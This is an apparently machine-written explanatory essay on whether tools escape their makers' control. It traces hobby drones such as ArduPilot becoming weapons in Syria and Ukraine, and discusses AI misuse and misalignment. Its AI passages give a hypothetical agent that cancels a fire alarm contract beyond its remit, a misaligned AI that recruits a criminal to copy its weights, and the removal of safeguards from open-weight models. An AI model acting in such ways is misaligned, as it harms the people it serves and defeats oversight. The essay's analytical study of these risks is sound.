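# Misuse of drones and AI, and the argument that tools escape their makers' control

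## The argument in outline, and the machines it is about

Small drones and AI models are general-purpose tools. The same drone can survey a field or carry a grenade, and the same AI model can draft a letter or help someone break into a computer network. Strangers often use such tools in ways that their makers (the people, projects or companies that design and release them) never intended, and some recent systems also take steps that neither the maker nor the user chose. This has led to a general worry that a powerful autonomous tool can escape the control of a maker who meant well. The full argument has five premises.

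1. Users and circumstances, as well as the maker, settle what a tool does in the world.
2. Makers cannot reliably foresee harmful uses while the design is still easy to change.
3. Once a tool has spread, its maker cannot take it back or police it.
4. A tool that chooses its own actions can do harm that neither its maker nor its user chose.
5. Responsibility for such harm is hard to assign, which weakens the incentive to prevent it.

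The conclusion is that makers' good intentions are not a sufficient safeguard.

The argument works by elimination. A maker who wants a tool to do no harm can try to decide what the tool is for, foresee the bad uses and design against them, restrict and recall the tool after release, or build it to do only what people tell it to. Premises 1 to 4 each rule out relying on one of these methods. Premise 5 casts doubt on whether fear of a lawsuit or prosecution would prevent harm where goodwill does not. The argument can therefore be strong for one tool and weak for another. If a maker can still switch a product off, premise 3 fails for that product and the maker's intentions still have some effect. A safeguard can be insufficient and still worth having, so the conclusion does not mean that technology always escapes its creators.

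Some of the premises look safer than others. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, give good examples of premise 1. ROS, a set of free robot software that its developers intended for civilian work, now supports military robots through a version named ROS-M, and both the US and the Chinese military reportedly use Llama, a family of AI models from Meta. They give less support to premise 2, which concerns foresight. They point out that it is not hard to predict that free software for steering by camera could be used in drone strikes, but it is hard to estimate how likely a given misuse is or to see where abstract research will lead. So premise 2 is false if it means that nobody could have seen the harm coming. It is more likely to be true of tools with a very wide range of uses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International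 AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, note that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use of an AI system in an open-ended setting.

On premise 5, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that developers, managers, operators, regulators and users may all share responsibility for an automated system. They do not treat this as bad in itself, since several parties can check one another if each knows its role and has the power to step in. The problem arises when no party's role covers a dangerous activity.

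### Two ways of losing control

The argument combines two failures that are easy to confuse. In the first, the wrong people direct the tool, and the maker has lost control over use, the power to decide who uses it and for what. In the second, nobody directs the tool, and its maker or user has lost control over behaviour, the power to decide what an autonomous tool does while it runs.

Suppose a company sells a drone that photographs roofs for surveyors. A burglar buys one and photographs the backs of houses to find out which families are away. The drone flies exactly where the burglar steers it, but the company has lost control over its use, since it would have refused the sale if it had known. Now suppose a shopkeeper gives an AI system access to the shop's email and accounts and asks it to cut spending before the end of the month. It cancels the fire alarm contract. Neither the shopkeeper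 nor the company that built the system wanted that, so both have lost control over the system's behaviour.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, draws a similar line. It defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system itself knowingly causing harm against that intent. It uses "knowingly" very broadly, and puts harm that a system causes unknowingly under a separate heading, mistakes. Control over behaviour covers both misalignment and mistakes, since the shopkeeper loses the fire alarm whether or not the system knows it is causing harm.

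They draw the line because the two problems call for different defenses. The developer tries to keep dangerous abilities out of a bad user's reach by restricting access, watching for suspicious requests and guarding the model against theft. For a misaligned system, the developer first tries to train it better and then, in case training fails, limits its permissions and monitors it closely, much as a security department treats an employee it does not trust.

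These remedies can conflict. A drone that obeys its pilot perfectly is also more useful to a burglar. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk that people will catastrophically misuse future AI agents of general intelligence. They also hold that alignment methods that don't increase this risk are possible in principle. A maker might, for instance, build a system that refuses some orders, but then the user has less control over it, and the maker has to ensure that it refuses the right ones.

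Real cases will not always fit neatly into one category. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help copy it out of its maker's computers, which would involve both misuse and misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a similar division but adds a third heading for harms that emerge from complex systems and that no single actor intended. It also cites an analysis of over 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly under any one heading. The distinction is still useful for asking whose instructions the machine was following in any incident.

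Loss of control over behaviour also varies widely in severity. Premise 4 requires only a smaller loss, like that of the shopkeeper, who can still cut off the system's access and ring the alarm company. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase "loss of control scenario" for far graver cases, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

### The parts of a small drone

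Most small drones are multicopters, which have a light airframe, a battery and several motors, commonly four, that each turn a propeller. The pilot controls the speed of the motors indirectly, through a circuit board called the flight controller. This board runs the autopilot, the software that stabilises the drone and flies it along a route.

PX4's *Basic Concepts*, an introduction for users of one free autopilot program, describes how a drone's parts work together. A gyroscope and an accelerometer measure how the craft is turning and accelerating, a barometer measures its height, and a magnetometer measures its heading. The autopilot software compares these readings with the movement set by the pilot's sticks or a stored route, and works out how fast each motor should turn. Electronic speed controllers then supply the motors with the power to turn at those speeds. This cycle repeats many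 times a second, which is why a beginner can hold a multicopter still in a breeze.

Two radio links may connect the drone to the ground. One carries the pilot's stick movements. The other is a two-way data link to a ground control station, a program on a laptop or phone that shows the drone's position and lets the user draw a route on a map. With a satellite positioning receiver, the drone can fly the route, return and land without anyone touching the sticks. PX4 does not require a manual control system for this.

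Anything else the drone carries is its payload, usually a camera. The flight controller has outputs for payloads, and the user can assign almost any output to almost any device, such as a camera trigger, a parachute or a gripper. A gripper opens on the same signal whatever it is holding. Whoever assembles the drone therefore chooses what it carries, and with that much of what it is used for. This is true even when the program comes from a project like ArduPilot, which began among hobbyists and offers its free autopilot software "for the peaceful benefit of all".

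Some drones also carry a companion computer, a second, more general computer that can analyse the camera's pictures and pass commands to the autopilot. The companion computer matters more to premise 4 than the autopilot does. A drone that flies from point to point along a stored route is automatic, but the user has picked every point. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about a thermostat, which responds to the temperature by a rule that may never change. A drone starts to choose its own actions, in the sense used in the argument, when onboard software decides from the camera's pictures what to fly towards.

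### AI models, agents and open weights

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label. Developers train the model rather than writing out its rules. They run it on enormous numbers of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the outputs improve. People generally use an AI system, which combines a model with other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system.

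Because an AI's behaviour comes from training, its maker can get a different behaviour from the one it intended and not notice. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Collecting the coin and going to that place had earned the same reward during training, so a perfect score could not show which the agent had learned. Nobody intended the result or misused anything, and it is a clear, harmless example of what premise 4 describes.

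An AI agent is a model with a goal and tools that carries out many steps without asking a person at each one. The tools might be a web browser, an email account or the ability to run programs. Software around the model runs a loop in which the model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. The shopkeeper's system was an agent. If it had only listed possible savings, the alarm contract would have stayed in force until a person cancelled it.

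How much an agent can do therefore depends heavily on what its users connect it to. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of letting an agent read a database but not alter it, which prevents one kind of damage without changing the model. They also warn against confusing an agent's freedom with its reliability, since people can give wide permissions to a system that performs badly. Reliability has been improving fast. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, but by July OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

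Premise 3 depends on how a maker releases a model. Many companies keep the weights on their own computers and give customers access through a website or programming interface. The company can watch for abuse, close an account, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model altogether. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, and its maker can do none of these things to copies on other people's machines. Bengio and colleagues report that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily, by training it further on harmful examples or deleting the code that blocks certain requests. Sites that host the files can take them down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find or keep a copy. It is also unclear who should be held responsible when someone alters a model for harmful ends.

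Outside researchers can study an open model and find its flaws, people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to anyone. Bengio and colleagues allow that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem either, because a thief who copied them would have the model without the maker's restrictions. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

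### People in, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe how closely a person supervises an autonomous machine by where the person stands relative to its "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A machine with a human in the loop waits for a person's decision before it acts. A machine with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A machine with a human out of the loop acts without a person approving its actions or watching to stop them. The shopkeeper could have approved each cancellation, watched the cancellations go through, ready to stop them, or read the accounts at the end of the month.

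The terms have a more exact meaning for weapons, at least in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Department of Defense considers a human to be in the loop when a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This includes some guided missiles that need no steering after launch. A human is on the loop when the operator can monitor the weapon and halt an attack, and out of the loop when the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention. The category depends on the person's part in choosing the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The department's rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they don't require manual control. A commander can exercise that judgment in deciding when, where and how to use the weapon. The rules don't cover autonomous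 cyber capabilities, and there is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV in June 2026, quotes revised US targeting doctrine on an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

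How much the person adds depends on whether they have the time and information to disagree. Bengio and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough scrutiny, and someone who approves a hundred proposals an hour may not really be checking them. Even an attentive person protects control over behaviour far better than control over use, because the person in the loop may be the one misusing the machine, as the burglar was when he flew the surveyor's drone.

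## Intended use, unintended use and misuse

The burglar's flights with the surveyor's drone were both unintended and wrong. These are separate properties, though people often confuse them because they so often occur together. An intended use is one that the maker designed the tool for and tells people to put it to, and any other use is unintended. Whether a use is wrong depends on what it does to people and how good the user's reasons are, not on what the maker planned. Gardeners use beer to protect their vegetables from slugs, which no brewer had in mind, and there is nothing wrong with it. A city that fits spikes to its benches to stop homeless people sleeping there is using the spikes as their designer intended, but many people would call that wrong.

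Misuse is harder to define, because people disagree about whose standard the user has to break. Shah and colleagues require harm against the developer's intent, so under their definition, using a tool to do the harm its developer built it for is not misuse. *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009), a UK Parliament briefing note, defines misuse as "any unethical intended use of science". The intention is presumably the user's, so this definition excludes accidents but includes the spiked bench. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, look for a standard that most countries have already accepted. They count a use of AI as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge what is happening. They admit that this covers only the clear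 cases. For example, societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and a researcher's own background will affect the answer.

Misuse, as people actually use the word, means a use that is wrongful or that breaks the maker's rules. A use can break the rules without being wrongful. If an AI company bars a whole country from its service, a student there who gets round the block to revise for an exam has broken the rules but harmed nobody. When someone complains of misuse, it therefore helps to ask which of the two they mean.

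### The two senses of dual use

Dual use is a property of a tool, whereas misuse is something a person does with it. Righetti and Boulanin trace the term "dual use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. People who work on arms and export control still use it narrowly, for technology with both civilian and military uses. More broadly, it means technology with a good or harmless intended use and a harmful unintended one. An army drone that carries blood to a field hospital shows dual use in the narrow sense, though few people would object to the flight. A stalker who hovers a camera drone outside a bedroom window puts it to a harmful, non-military use.

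The wider sense covers nearly everything, even scissors, since people can stab each other with them. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”*, tries to narrow it by sorting dual-use items into research, technologies and artefacts. He defines a technology as the knowledge of how to make something, such as a design or a blueprint. People can assemble an improvised weapon from ordinary artefacts like fertiliser, nails and mobile phones, or use knowledge to design a weapon from scratch. Forge gives the example of a technique for spraying bacteria as a fine mist to control gypsy moths, which would also work for anthrax because the two bacteria are very similar. A government can recover more easily from failing to control artefacts than from failing to control knowledge, because it can still stop the next shipment of fertiliser but can't make people forget how to build a weapon.

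A small drone is an artefact that becomes an improvised weapon when someone straps a grenade underneath it. The published source code of its autopilot is knowledge, and an engineer can build a new weapon around it.

Forge then argues that a merely possible bad use should not make an item dual use, and that the label should depend on time and place. His example is scissors, which are dual use between the airport's security screen and the baggage claim. He judges artefacts by threat, meaning a group that intends the bad use, and research by risk, meaning some real likelihood that someone will use the findings to design weapons. He provisionally defines an item as dual use if there is a high enough risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone can use it in an improvised weapon, provided that weapons were not its primary purpose.

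This definition keeps the category manageable, but it covers only weapons, so it leaves out burglars, stalkers and anyone who uses an AI model for fraud. It also rests on a value judgement that many readers will reject. Forge classes all weapons innovation as a bad use, even when a friendly state does it for national defence. He says he is assuming this without argument, though he has argued for it elsewhere. Someone who thinks a country may arm itself against an invader would draw the boundary differently. Forge accepts that the classification depends on such values and asks people to state theirs.

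He also thinks it pointless to call an object dual use if it is so common that nobody can control its supply. That is sensible advice for a regulator with a limited budget. But it means small drones would stop counting as dual use once they had spread beyond anyone's control, which is when the problem is worst according to premise 3.

### Methods, data and habits

Methods can pass from one setting to another, as devices do. Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods developers use to align AI models work for any purpose. The training that teaches a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also teach it to refuse questions about a massacre. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Export controls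 could not have stopped this, because the methods were already in published papers.

Work habits are even harder to trace. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, studies drone swarms that a Dutch research project is developing for both soldiers and emergency services. Longo warns that data, algorithms and categories move between civil and military uses, and that early choices about what an operator sees on the screen can become fixed in training and standard procedure. Suppose a fire service's swarm flags anyone moving against the flow of an evacuation, because that person may be lost or hurt. If the police then borrow the system for a protest, an officer may well read the same flag as a sign of trouble, even though no one has decided to treat these people as suspects.

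One contributor to *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, complains that concentrating on the most worrying dual uses has led people to neglect less immediate ones. People with this focus would overlook cases like the fire service's flag. But if every method and habit that could do harm somewhere is dual use, then so are statistics and map-reading, and we have to ask again, as Forge does, who is actually likely to do the harm.

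### Whether the designer's plan settles the use

According to Premise 1, users and circumstances, as well as the maker, determine what a tool does. The philosopher Don Ihde defends a similar view in *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination* (2008). He uses the term "designer fallacy" for the belief that a designer can build a tool's purposes and uses into it. The term echoes the "intentional fallacy" in literary criticism, the supposed mistake of thinking that a poem means whatever its author intended. For example, Spencer Silver was trying to develop a strong glue and got a very weak one, and another designer saw that it could be used for removable sticky notes.

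Designers have considerable influence over how people use their products. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers down whatever they think of the speed limit. In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) uses the idea that objects carry "scripts", built-in prompts to behave in a certain way, and argues that designers have a specific responsibility because they write these scripts. This is the best reply to Ihde. Designers can't determine every use, but they can make some uses much easier than others, and most people do use a toaster as the manual describes.

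Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, presents an account, developed with Pieter Vermaas, that accommodates both points. A use plan is a series of actions, some of them involving the object, that a person intends to use to reach a goal. The usual plan for a car includes opening the door, starting the engine and releasing the handbrake. Someone who bakes an egg on the bonnet in Death Valley is also using the car, but on a different plan. Designers work out use plans and communicate them through manuals, advertisements and the shape of the product, and users are free to replace them. Houkes mentions the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who used airliners as flying bombs. In his terms they became designers, because anyone who constructs a new plan and communicates it takes on that role.

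On this view, "improper use" is mainly a social and legal notion. Society gives professional designers' plans a privileged status, but an improper plan can work extremely well. The privilege also brings duties. For example, if a driver puts leaded petrol in a car with a catalytic converter and it then runs badly, the dealer can blame her only if someone had told her that the fuel requirement had changed.

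A critic might say that the theory can't lose, since anyone who departs from the designer's plan is promptly made a designer. I think there is a more serious difficulty in how it grades plans. <br>

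## How hobby drones became weapons

In 2007 small drones were a hobbyists' project, and by 2025 they were among the main weapons of a European war. Nobody who started the hobby planned this, so drones are the main evidence for premise 1, that users and circumstances help determine what a tool does.

### A cheap autopilot for model planes

Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, started the website DIY Drones in May 2007 while he was building a pilotless aircraft with a Lego robotics kit. A year later, *ArduPilot and other Arduino-based DIY Drones projects* (Mellis, 2008) described one of the site's projects to electronics hobbyists, a $110 set of parts for flying a model plane. Its promoters called it "the world's cheapest autopilot". They published the source code and the circuit board designs, so anyone with some skill could copy or change it.

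The work on ArduPilot quickly passed to other people, according to the history on the project's website. Jordi Muñoz, who had won a robotics competition with a self-flying helicopter, founded the company 3D Robotics with Anderson in 2009 and released the first ArduPilot board that May. Jason Short rewrote the program from scratch over the following winter. His version could circle a point, bring a plane home and cope with the loss of the pilot's radio signal. By the end of 2010 an outside group had a working variant of the code, and the first clone of a later circuit board appeared in 2012. Short handed over the lead on the multicopter software that year. In 2016 3D Robotics stopped funding the developers, who set up a non-profit organisation, and their relations with Anderson soured. The founders had therefore lost much of their say over the project years before its use as a weapon made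 the news.

The early uses were mostly harmless or helpful. In 2014 searchers found a missing light aircraft in Florida with the help of an ArduPilot plane, and in 2015 two enthusiasts flew fifty planes together.

In a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Flying Under the Radar* (2018), Anderson said that amateurs had outpaced the defence industry by doing the opposite of what it did. They kept production costs low, tolerated unreliability, avoided regulation where they could and aimed at a mass consumer market. Anderson was describing a business strategy, but much of it also suits a drone that will fly only once and so has to be cheap. If one in five fails, the attacker can send more.

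### Islamic State

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, had no aircraft industry but could use drones sold in shops. Righetti and Boulanin write that it and other armed groups have been misusing such drones for almost a decade, together with open-source ground-control software such as QGround. The groups found new ways to fight and carry out terrorist attacks in the Middle East, and ways round the no-fly zones that some manufacturers program into their drones.

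Almost anyone would call this misuse, but the makers could do little about it. Although a shop can refuse a customer it suspects, anyone can download a free program without permission.

### Ukraine from 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian soldiers adapted commercial drones on a far larger scale. Righetti and Boulanin think this was possible mainly because of low prices, and that 3D printing and open-source software also helped. Many of these are first-person view (FPV) drones, which the pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera, usually through goggles. People had raced FPV drones for years, and many racers used Betaflight, a free flight-control program. Ukrainian manufacturers now use Betaflight widely in kamikaze drones, which fly into a target and explode.

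These manufacturers are better described as designers than as users, because they have what Houkes calls a use plan of their own. Yaroslav Azhnyuk was running Petcube, a pet camera company, when Russia invaded, and has since founded several drone businesses. On the podcast Latent Space, he described going from "cameras that fling treats to pets" to cameras that fling explosives at the occupiers, and said it would be immoral not to fight back. Such products are intended for attack. The hobbyists lost the power to decide what other makers would build from their work.

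ArduPilot was also used in war well before it became famous for it. One participant in *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a discussion on the project's forum, wrote that the Ukrainian R18 drone ran entirely on ArduPilot. Scroll.media's *Spider's Web* (2025) reports that Russian forces found remnants of the software in a captured "Baba Yaga", a large six-rotor Ukrainian drone, in February 2025.

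### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, after about eighteen months of preparation, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russia's long-range bombers with small drones it had smuggled into Russia. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describes how the attack worked. Ukrainian agents brought in around 150 drones and hid them in wooden cabins on ordinary cargo trucks. Russian drivers, who reportedly did not know what they were carrying, parked near the air bases at set times. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control, 117 drones took off, and the trucks blew up. The drones had so little distance to cover that they arrived before the air defences could react. President Zelenskyy said there were as many operators as drones, and according to CSIS they flew the drones from outside Russia over Russian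 mobile phone networks.

The Security Service named four targets, but *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts five. Russia's defence ministry mentioned a further attack in the far eastern Amur region, though no damage there was confirmed. The table gives CSIS's distances for the four named bases and the losses that *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* report from satellite images.

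| Air base | Distance from Ukraine | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Belaya (Siberia) | over 4,000 km | three Tu-95 and four Tu-22M3 bombers |
| Olenya (Arctic) | about 1,900 km | four Tu-95 bombers, one An-12 transport |
| Ivanovo | about 700 km | none visible |
| Dyagilevo | about 470 km | none visible |

The Security Service of Ukraine said in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that its drones had hit 41 aircraft, destroying most of them beyond repair and costing Russia over $7 billion. In a later statement, *June 1, 2025*, the agency described all 41 as "destroyed". Moscow admitted only that the drones had struck several planes, according to NewsNation's *Ukraine’s drone attack on Russian warplanes was a serious blow* (2025).

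Independent estimates are much closer to one another. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, put the likely toll at eleven bombers and one transport, and cited US officials who believed that Ukraine had destroyed around ten aircraft. Nearly a year later, Kristensen and colleagues gave the same number of bombers, with one more Tu-95 reportedly damaged. The Insider collected other analysts' counts, which ranged from 12 to 23 aircraft. The highest count came from the drones' video and included damaged planes. The video also shows hits at Ivanovo and Dyagilevo, where some drones may have failed to explode or start a fire. The drones may therefore have reached many more aircraft than they destroyed, but the evidence does not support a count of 41 destroyed.

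The Security Service of Ukraine reported in *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia's rear* that 34% of the cruise missile carriers at Russia's main airfields were "hit". Some news reports misstated this as a third of Russia's long-range bombers being destroyed. Liang cites an estimate from the month before the attack that Russia had 52 Tu-95s in service, and seven is about 13% of that.

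Even on the lower count, the exchange was very lopsided. CSIS puts the price of each drone at $600 to $1,000, so all 117 cost at most about $117,000, not counting the trucks and a year and a half of secret work. Russia no longer builds the Tu-95, and Kristensen and colleagues report that it has since gathered most of its remaining Tu-95s at a base in the Far East.

### What ArduPilot contributed

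Mobile phone networks delay video and commands, and a small drone would soon crash if each correction took half a second to arrive. ArduPilot kept the drones level, at the right height and on the right heading until the next command arrived. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) also credits ArduPilot with the navigation. The Security Service said that some drones switched to a planned route when they lost their signal. Hobbyists want an autopilot to do the same when a model plane flies out of radio range.

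Ukraine may also have trained image-recognition software on old bombers in its museums to help operators hit weak points. CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone attacked autonomously. Drones that select their own targets would raise a separate problem. ArduPilot's makers had lost control over how their software was used, but as far as anyone outside the operation knows, the drones went where Ukrainians wanted them to go.

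CSIS attributes the success less to new technology than to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics. Ukraine could probably have used another autopilot, such as PX4, which is also free. That makes ArduPilot less important to the result, but it doesn't help a maker who wants to prevent such uses, because withdrawing one program would have left others available.

### The founders' reactions

404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes Anderson's LinkedIn comment below footage of the attack: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy". Rudra's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* reproduces a separate post on X in which Anderson named Muñoz and Short as the other creators.

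Short wrote on X that he "just wanted to make flying robots" and would never have predicted such an outcome (Hamill, 2025, *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*). Whether he could have predicted it is a question for premise 2. Short also wrote that the drones had taken out half of Russia's strategic bombers, which is more than even Ukraine claimed.

Neither man condemned the attack in these posts, although the project's code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018) asks developers to pledge that they will not knowingly support the weaponisation of systems that run the software. The code also lists knowingly using such weapons as unacceptable behaviour for contributors. But a Ukrainian officer who downloads the program without joining the project has made no such pledge. The operation was an unintended use of the software. Whether it was misuse depends on whether it was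 wrong to destroy bombers that Russia was using against Ukrainian cities, and many people would say it was not wrong.

The developers know how little the pledge can do. In the forum discussion about military use, one of them conceded that people use ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts, and said that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such use. Even a refusal to help is hard to keep up. In another discussion, *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, someone asked how the software coped with electronic warfare in Ukraine. The first person to reply warned that the subject was divisive but still gave a general answer. Another person replied on behalf of the project that it would not discuss military matters.

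### Why conversion was easy

Low price is the first reason hobby drones became weapons. Kelsey Atherton, a drone expert quoted by Scroll.media, considers the biggest innovation to be "the scale allowed by cheap drones with good-enough software". An army that loses a $1,000 drone can send another. It can also afford to let hundreds of soldiers experiment, and some will find uses no planner would have thought of.

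The parts are also general-purpose. A motor, battery or camera made for a toy works equally well in a weapon, and a seller cannot tell from an order for propellers how the buyer will use them. Open-source code may have no seller at all, and someone who needs a function the program lacks can add it without asking the original developers.

Hobby software becomes easier to misuse as it improves. Righetti and Boulanin point out that a mature, tested and documented package takes much less effort to misuse than a theoretical paper. They also rate flight-control software as riskier than an open-source surgical robot, because people can misuse it more directly and a drone can carry the harm further. Volunteers spent years fixing ArduPilot's faults and writing its manuals, which made it safer for farmers and mapmakers, but soldiers could use each improvement too.

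Hobby drones could become weapons because peaceful and armed drones need to do nearly the same things. Both have to stay stable in the wind, navigate to a place and carry a load. One ArduPilot contributor wrote on the forum of having "always cringed a bit" at the software's support for dropping bags of flour or fruit, since working out where they will land is the same problem as aiming a bomb. A maker could remove that function, but could not sell a drone without stable flight or navigation.

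### The toll

Estimates now attribute most military casualties in the Ukraine war to drones. Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, told the Kyiv Independent (2026) that drones account for 70% to 80% of Russian casualties. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) cites a Latvian intelligence report that gives the same range for both armies.

Ukraine's own figures are higher. It attributed 96% of 35,351 Russian casualties in March 2026 to drones, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers ‘record’ soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production* (2026). The defence minister said that Ukraine had video of every strike in the count. The video is good evidence that the strikes took place, but relying on it probably inflates the drones' share because, unlike artillery shells, drones film their own attacks. All these estimates come from Ukraine or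 a country that supports it, and cover all kinds of drones, including some that owe little to hobbyists.

According to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024. On 25 December 2025, a short-range drone hit a car in which volunteers were evacuating people from Kostiantynivka, killing an aid worker. Earlier that month, another killed a woman and injured her two adult children in Horlivka, which Russia occupies. The head of the mission said these drones had made many places near the front effectively uninhabitable.

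In its most recent monthly count, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine attributes 68 deaths and 380 injuries in October 2026 to short-range drones. That was 19% of all civilian casualties, down from about 26% in 2025. The share fell because other weapons were killing and injuring more people.

The sources that describe the danger give no comparable figures for armed groups and criminals elsewhere. Righetti and Boulanin say that a home-made mobile weapon is within reach of "any motivated individual or group", and they list militias, terrorists and criminals among the likely users. They give examples but no counts. This wide access is a reason to expect more attacks, but the number of people who could build such a weapon doesn't reliably predict how many will.

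### Whether it would have happened anyway

Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, told Hamill that stopping the use of open source because of drone attacks would be like banning knives after a stabbing. She mentioned drones that carry blood between London hospitals. ArduPilot's stated purposes include search and rescue, mapping and farming, and these benefits came from the same openness that helped Islamic State. Righetti and Boulanin also think that closing off robotics research indiscriminately would be very damaging. But the comparison with knives is limited, because a knife doesn't let one person attack an airfield from another country.

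The military use has defenders too. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) conclude that Ukraine's skill with drones contributed significantly to halting the largest land invasion in Europe since 1945. Someone who accepts that may well think the world is better off because people used drones in ways the hobbyists hadn't planned. That view is compatible with premise 1, which concerns who decides how a tool is used, not whether the uses are good. But it does count against treating every loss of control over use as a disaster.

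A stronger objection is that states would have built attack drones without hobbyists. Armies were flying armed drones before DIY Drones existed. Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025. Long-range missiles and drones caused 55% of Ukraine's civilian casualties in October 2026, nearly three times the share caused by short-range drones. These are military weapons used as their makers intended, so they are not evidence that tools escape their makers' control.

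Armed drones already existed, but hobbyists made a small version cheap enough to throw away and simple enough to build without an aircraft industry. This probably made only a modest difference to Russia, which could have paid engineers to write an autopilot. Ukraine might have done the same, but more slowly, and in 2022 it had very little time. Islamic State would have struggled much more without other people's drones and software.

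## Whether makers can foresee harmful uses

Jason Short said he would never have predicted the attack on Russia's bombers, which is a familiar kind of defence. If makers can't foresee such uses, it is unfair to blame them and pointless to tell them to take more care. Premise 2 is narrower than this defence, because it concerns only the time when the design is still easy to change. Even an accurate warning is of little use to a maker if it arrives after the tool has spread.

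### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the problem its best-known form in a 1980 book. People can control a technology in its early stages, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that by the time those consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". For example, when a town gets its first cars, it can still put its shops anywhere, but nobody knows how bad the traffic will be. Fifty years later everyone knows, but the shops, houses and jobs all depend on the roads.

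*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects of a technology become clear only as people build it into products, use it on a large scale and come to rely on it. Early ignorance of them is therefore not simply due to a lack of effort.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than relying mainly on better forecasting. According to Genus and Stirling, he looked for four signs that a technology would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Nuclear power has all four. By this test a hobby drone looks easy to correct, because it has none of these traits and its owner can change the program in an afternoon. But the maker can't correct it for the owner. ArduPilot's developers could not make strangers delete their copies of the code,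 whereas a government can order a power company to shut down a reactor.

Some critics think the choice between "too early" and "too late" is too simple, because people can learn about a technology and change it while they are developing it. ArduPilot's history partly supports this view. Its developers worked on it for years before anyone used it to attack an air base, and they had many chances to reconsider, so what they knew during those years matters.

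### Three failures

"Nobody could have known" can cover three different failures. Suppose a company sells small electronic tags for finding lost keys, and stalkers start hiding them in people's coats. Perhaps nobody at the company had thought of this, perhaps someone raised it and the others thought it would hardly ever happen, or perhaps they all expected it and sold the tags anyway. An outsider looking for ways to misuse the tags could have helped in the first case, and better evidence about stalkers could have helped in the second, but in the third the company had already foreseen the harm.

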